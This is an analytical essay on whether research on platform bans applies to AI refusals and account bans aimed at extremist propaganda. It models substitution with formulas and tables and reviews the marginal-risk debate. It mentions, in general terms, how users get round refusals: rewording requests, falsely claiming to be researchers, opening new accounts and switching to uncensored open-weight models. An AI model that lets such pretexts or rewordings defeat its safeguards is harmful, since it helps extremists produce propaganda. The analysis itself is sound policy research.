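A finding about platform bans applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it also exist when a model refuses a request or a company closes an account. Kiwi Farms lost more casual users than core ones because casual users cared too little to follow it around the internet, and some people who ask a chatbot for extremist material probably care just as little. Britain First lost 99 per cent of its followers because Facebook controlled its access to them, and no AI company has that kind of control over a group.

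The table applies this test to ten findings. The last column shows the confidence in each yes-or-no answer for AI.

| Finding on platforms | What made it true | Does that hold for AI? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans deter casual users more than committed ones | Casual users make little effort to find a replacement | Yes, but AI has fewer users this casual | Moderate |
| Uneven rules send users to lenient services | Users know of a lenient service and can afford to move | Yes, and moving costs less | High for organised groups, moderate for individuals |
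| Banned users open new accounts | Signing up is quick and checks are weak | Yes | High |
| Groups adapt to written rules | They choose their own wording | Yes | High |
| Bans cost investigators information | Investigators could read the posts | Partly, since only the company could read the conversations | Moderate |
| Banned groups lose their audience | The platform holds the audience | No, except for chatbots with a following of their own | High |
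| Removing leaders breaks up a network | Members meet through their leaders | No | High |
| The replacement reaches fewer people | Smaller platforms have fewer users | No, because the group keeps its channels | High |
| Bans cause public grievance | Followers see the ban and leaders can exploit it | Probably much less | Low |
| Outside researchers can watch what follows | Posts are public | No | High |

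### Casual users and lenient providers

Facebook's removals worked best on people who barely knew the hate groups and had no reason to look for them. AI companies have few users this passive, because someone who requests a recruitment leaflet almost always means to. Their casual users are acting on a passing idea, like a teenager who wants a racist meme for a group chat. Because he has decided to ask, he will probably try a little harder to get what he wants than someone who once scrolled past a hate group's post.

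Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how people react when a model refuses their requests. Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 models to compare what such pairs of users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal made the user less likely to write again, by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six it had no clear effect. For one version of GPT-3.5, the estimate pointed towards more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying.

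These results fit the idea that refusals deter some people and not others, but they are only distantly related to extremism. The logs cover any request with a slight sign of risk, and the largest fall was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. More importantly, a user who stops writing may have given up or opened another chatbot, and the logs look the same in both cases.

Whether users move to another model depends on what they know and how hard it is to switch. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider when one company's safeguards would make no difference because a competitor's model is equally capable and more lenient. Dangerous users would have to know about the lenient model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider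 the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Its example is a terrorist developing a biological weapon, who might pick a famous model over a more lenient one he has never heard of. Organised propagandists are more likely to meet the first two conditions. Boko Haram's units already had accounts with several companies and lost no followers when they switched. A lone user may know only ChatGPT. Public rankings of models by how often they refuse put useful pressure on companies whose models refuse least, but such a user can also use them to find a more lenient model.

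Government rules may make the unevenness worse. Mitts found that regulators put the most pressure on the biggest platforms, and Olaizola Rosenblat cites Telegram as a key example, because it is close to the size at which the European Union's strictest duties begin but has avoided them. Something similar could happen with AI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones. Those reviews concern cyberattacks, but a review of extremist misuse with the same gap would make closed models stricter without affecting open-weight models, their main substitute.

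### New accounts and reworded requests

Banned users come back on both kinds of service. HSToday reports that Boko Haram's trained users learned to switch accounts if a company blocked one or if using it became risky, and that contacts outside Nigeria helped the group's units manage their accounts and subscriptions.

The success of repeated suspensions on Twitter does not carry over to AI chatbots. Suspensions wore down Islamic State supporters because each new account started with no followers. A banned chatbot user loses his saved conversations and perhaps a month's subscription, but his new account is as useful as the old one within minutes. For repeated bans to have a similar effect, an AI company would have to make signing up harder, for example by checking identity documents or refusing payment cards used on banned accounts.

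Extremist groups can also adapt to a chatbot's rules more easily than to a platform's. When a group disguises a post to get past moderators, some readers will miss its meaning too, as with a picture of a lion that only sympathisers understand. But a chatbot user can disguise his request without disguising what he publishes. For example, he can ask for the harmless parts of a leaflet and add the slogans himself.

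Users can also misstate their purpose. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reports that compliance on his organisation's benchmark rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of declaring a harmful purpose. The technical content of the requests was the same.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest keeping the details of detection private, because people who know exactly where a line is can stay just within it. They compare this to tax authorities, which rarely explain how they catch fraud. Secrecy also hurts honest users, who cannot tell why a model refused them or how to show that they meant no harm. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its rules and keeping only its detection methods secret.

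### What investigators can see

Police, journalists and researchers could all read much of what extremists posted on Twitter, so a suspension took information away from all of them. Conversations with a chatbot are private. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, the police lost no information, because OpenAI had told them nothing. But OpenAI lost track of her, so it could not warn them later.

Banning a user from an AI service therefore deprives investigators of information only if the company would have shared what it saw. Refusing a request doesn't deprive them of any as long as the user stays. They lose far more if strict rules persuade someone to run a model on his own computer, where no company sees what he asks. These conclusions deserve only moderate confidence because they rest on one well-documented ban and on reasoning about what careful users would do.

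### Followers, leaders and grievance

The most reliable finding in research on deplatforming is that people lose audience when platforms remove them. This does not carry over to AI help, because a propagandist keeps his followers when a model refuses to help him.

Chatbots that attract users of their own are an exception. If a character like the supposed Islamic State leader that Hall met on Character.ai had thousands of regular users, deleting it would cut them off, and its creator would have to win them back under another name. For companies that host user-made characters, the studies of banned influencers are a reasonable guide to the effects of deleting one.

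Removing leaders broke up networks on Facebook because ordinary members met one another through those leaders. Chatbot users do not meet one another through the chatbot. Boko Haram's AI units come closest to a network with a centre, since a few trained people asked questions on behalf of many fighters. Closing a unit's accounts would cut off those fighters for a while, but the unit's members would still be in the same camp with the same commanders, and they could sign up again or use another service.

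It is harder to judge whether the findings about grievance carry over. When a platform bans a leader, followers notice, and the leader can complain of political bias. A chatbot's refusal happens in private, and historians and novelists get refusals too, so it is harder to portray as persecution. Google's app-store rule also suggests that less noticeable restrictions cause less grievance, since it drew little attention and caused no visible move to Gab.

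Mitts also thought that bans can radicalise people by making them feel personally rejected, which can happen without any publicity. Someone who treats a companion chatbot as his closest friend might take the loss of his account harder than a suspension from Twitter. If an AI company announced that it would no longer serve a political movement, the movement's leaders could make the same complaint they make about platforms. Confidence that these effects carry over to AI is low because the evidence on grievance comes from platform bans.

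Researchers could measure displacement on platforms because they could read what the same person wrote on Twitter and then on Gab. If someone leaves ChatGPT for another chatbot, each company can see only the conversations on its own service, and outsiders can see neither set. Kireyev's method would help with the conversations on the first service. It needs only a company's existing logs, costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, and avoids an experiment in which the company would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose to see what users did. But it cannot be used to track anyone to another service.

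### A formula for the share of help prevented

How much a restriction achieves depends on how much the provider blocks and on what the blocked users do next. Let *b* be the share of requests that the provider blocks, *s* the share of blocked users who find a substitute, and *q* the value of the substitute relative to the original help. A blocked user who finds no substitute loses all of the help. One who finds a substitute loses 1 − *q* of it. The share of help prevented is therefore:

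*b* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × (1 − *q*)] = *b* × (1 − *s* × *q*)

The numbers below are invented. In each case except the fifth, the provider blocks 60 per cent of requests.

| | *b* | *s* | *q* | Help prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Committed users | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Casual users, substitute as good as the original | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% |
| Committed users, substitute as good as the original | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 6% |
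| Committed users, stricter provider | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Committed users, very poor substitute | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 57% |

The quality of the substitute (*q*) hardly matters for casual users, because most of them never look for one. For committed users it matters more than anything the provider does, and the provider has almost no influence over it. The provider does control the share of requests it blocks (*b*), but blocking 90 per cent of committed users' requests instead of 60 raises the share prevented by only 8 points, while replacing a good substitute with a very poor one raises it by 40.

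A company that looks only at the average share of help prevented could easily overestimate how much harm its restriction prevents. Suppose casual users send 900 of every 1,000 extremist requests and committed users send the other 100. Given the figures in the first two rows of the table, the restriction prevents 48 per cent of the help overall. But if the committed users' requests account for 80 per cent of the potential harm, it prevents only about 24 per cent of the harm.

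The result can even be negative, meaning that the restriction leaves extremists better off. This happens if a substitute is better for the user than the original (*q* > 1) and *s* × *q* is also greater than 1. Refusals could have this effect if they pushed a group to set up a private model that never refuses and leaves no record, and the group then did more with it than it had with a commercial chatbot.

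In the formula, every blocked request counts as coming from a different user, and rewording a request until the same model answers counts as a kind of substitution. The formula leaves out delay, the chance of catching someone, and the burden on legitimate users. Much of the disagreement about whether AI restrictions are worthwhile comes from these three factors.

### Why the substitute is usually better for text than for an audience

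The case of Britain First shows that a ban can work even when the banned group moves to another platform. Facebook removed the whole page, so *b* was 1. The group moved to Gab, so *s* was also 1. But its following on Gab was about 0.6 per cent of its Facebook following, so by that measure *q* was 0.006 and the ban prevented more than 99 per cent of the benefit. The group had valued Facebook for the other people on it, and it could not take them to Gab.

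Even on platforms, *q* depended on what the user wanted. Regular Parler users mainly wanted posts from people who agreed with them, which several other sites had, and their use of fringe sites did not measurably fall when Parler closed. Bans greatly reduced leaders' ability to find strangers to recruit but often did much less harm to members who wanted company.

Whichever model writes a leaflet, the group posts it in the same channel to the same readers, who neither know nor care which company's software produced it. Once a translation is accurate and reads naturally, a better model cannot improve it much. If every model refused, a movement with a fluent writer could still produce the leaflet without AI, but more slowly.

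Good substitutes are also plentiful. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 collections of files linked to the removal of safeguards. About two-thirds were compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is much smaller, but the copies make it harder to take any one model offline.

For propaganda text, *q* is probably close to 1. This is a judgement based on how propaganda is produced, because few studies make the relevant comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have. Tech Against Terrorism compared models with web searches and found that 15 of 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. For propaganda,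 the useful comparison is between one chatbot and the next one a propagandist would try.

Some propaganda work may still have a lower *q*. A small private model may write poorly in a language with little text online. It may also have trouble keeping a prospective recruit talking for weeks, or posting as hundreds of invented forum members without contradicting itself. Refusals by the leading companies should hinder these uses more than they hinder leaflet writing, at least until private models catch up.

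### The argument about marginal risk

The term 1 − *s* × *q* measures what a blocked user loses, which is close to what AI policy researchers call marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed models, web searches and older technology.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six could not establish on their own that open-weight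 models had made the world more dangerous, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also reached opposite conclusions about two examples. In early 2024, they found that open-weight models added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. Models have become much better at this work since. They found that open-weight models did add a lot to the production of fake sexual images of real people, because someone with no skill could now make them. AI help with writing a leaflet resembles the software example, since extremists have always been able to write. A chatbot that recruits is more like the fake images, because it could let a movement with no skilled recruiters hold thousands of patient conversations.

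The answer depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. With the more recent baseline, every model can look safe while the total danger grows. If each of 20 successive models adds 3 per cent to the help that extremists can get, no single release looks important, but the total help increases by 81 per cent.

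The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) responds that developers or regulators should first set a level of risk they will tolerate, then judge each small increase against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the kind of substitute model matters. A lenient closed model is a poor reason for other companies to loosen their restrictions, because its developer can withdraw or tighten it within days, whereas an equally lenient open-weight model stays available whatever its developer later decides.

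Some AI companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the 13 developers with published safety frameworks did this in some form. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It could do so only if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it had to announce the change and remain stricter than the competitor. Those frameworks cover severe harms such as biological weapons. It would be even easier to use the same reasoning to excuse lax rules on propaganda, because AI help with propaganda has better substitutes.

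Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely measure a competitor's safeguards accurately and has a commercial reason to underestimate them. The approach also lets the least responsible company set the standard for the rest. They doubt that any airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety because more people had died on a rival's flights.

Another reply is that there are so few leading developers that none can call its contribution small. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three to ten, so one developer's share of the total risk would be between a third and a tenth. This is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it poorly predicts what happens if one developer changes its rules, because one company's refusals achieve little while a lenient competitor remains. The argument therefore supports common rules much more strongly than it supports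 any company acting alone.

### Restricting production or restricting distribution

If extremists have such a good substitute for a model, companies and governments might do better to focus on how propaganda spreads. Much of the reasoning for this comes from Anderljung and Hazell, who describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces some response. Restrictions on capabilities come early in the chain, when least is known about what the person intends, so they tend to affect legitimate users too. A platform can see the finished post, the account that published it and the people who reacted, while an AI company may see only a request to translate three paragraphs.

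Whether propaganda comes from a human writer, a commercial chatbot or a private model, someone still has to distribute it. Anderljung and Hazell note that an influence campaign on social media achieves nothing unless its content spreads widely, and that platforms could make that harder by checking account holders' identities or charging a small fee. Checks and fees would also burden dissidents and poor users, so they share the problem that makes early restrictions unattractive.

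Several later writers doubt that restricting access can work for long. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that restriction becomes less practical as more developers can build advanced systems, and want society to prepare for the capabilities that will spread anyway. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that dangerous capabilities stay out of general reach for a few months at most, because of open-weight models and widespread paid access. They would rather focus on the steps an attacker still has to complete after gaining access.

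Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly, even as the cost of building the best model keeps rising. Restricting a fixed ability therefore only delays access to it. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and thinks it is worth having if people use it to prepare defences. For translating a speech or drafting a leaflet, that delay is mostly over, because freely available models can already do both.

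Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss hacking and biological attacks, and they mainly oppose governments trying to control for years who can obtain AI models, so their arguments apply less directly to refusals. A company that trains its own chatbot to decline a request for a recruitment leaflet burdens society far less than such controls would. Even a small benefit could justify the refusals, provided the chatbot seldom turns away people with legitimate requests.

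Anderljung and Hazell themselves support restricting capabilities where action at later stages is not enough, where the potential harm is large, and where the restriction can be well targeted. Targeting is the main difficulty with propaganda, and their way of weighing it can be written as a product. The restriction does more good than harm if the result is greater than 1:

(misuses ÷ legitimate uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per legitimate use) × (share of misuses blocked ÷ share of legitimate uses blocked) × (loss per blocked misuse ÷ loss per blocked legitimate use)

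Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a committed extremist, and answering it does 100 times as much harm as answering a legitimate request does good. The first two terms then multiply to 0.1. With the earlier numbers for committed users, an extremist loses 28 per cent of the value of a blocked request. Legitimate users who give up as easily as the casual users in that example lose 86 per cent. The last term, the ratio of these losses, is about 0.33, so the historian loses about three times as large a share of the help as the propagandist does.

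The result then depends on how well the model distinguishes extremists' requests from legitimate ones. If it blocks 99.5 per cent of extremists' requests and 0.34 per cent of legitimate ones, about the rates Anthropic reported for its Fable 5.1 model on clear cases, the product is about 9.5, meaning the restriction does about 9.5 times as much good as harm. If it blocks 60 per cent of extremists' requests and 10 per cent of legitimate ones, the product is 0.2, and the restriction does five times as much harm as good. Openly violent requests are closer to the first case. Requests to translate a sermon or draw a lion are closer to the second, and a company would do better to answer them.

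Defenders of restrictions at the AI provider have another argument that the formula leaves out. The company behind a commercial chatbot has a record of what a user asked, including any attempts to get round a refusal. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating users who consistently produce suspicious material. They also point out that a provider can make later stages work better, for example by marking its output or keeping copies, so that a platform can recognise where a text came from. Paraphrasing can defeat the marks, and storing everything people write creates a privacy problem.

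Friction and detection conflict, though. The more often a model refuses extremists, the more reason the careful ones have to switch to a private model, and the fewer remain for the company to notice. Leaving a suspicious user's account open and answering his harmless requests would let the company keep monitoring him, but it would also mean doing some of his translation for him. That may help him little, since he could easily get the translation elsewhere.

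Hadley, in the Combating Terrorism Center article, also rejects the assumption that harm comes from one decisive piece of information. He expects a model to do more damage over a long exchange, by settling someone's doubts or taking their plan seriously. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases, but if he is right, it weakens the case for relying on platform moderation. When a chatbot talks a lonely man into violence or helps him plan an attack, no post appears on a platform for moderators to remove.

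Platforms are also less dependable than they were at removing extremist content. A leaflet that AI companies decline to write can still reach a large audience on X or Telegram. This makes restrictions on production look better by comparison, but the substitutes for a chatbot are as good as before. Persuading one large platform to remove a movement's channels would probably still reduce the movement's audience more than persuading one AI company to refuse its requests.

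Most of the effort to limit leaflets, memes and translations should therefore go into restricting their distribution. AI companies should refuse openly violent requests for this material and answer most of the ambiguous ones. Their restrictions matter most in private conversations that encourage violence and in help with planning attacks, where the AI company may be the only one able to intervene.
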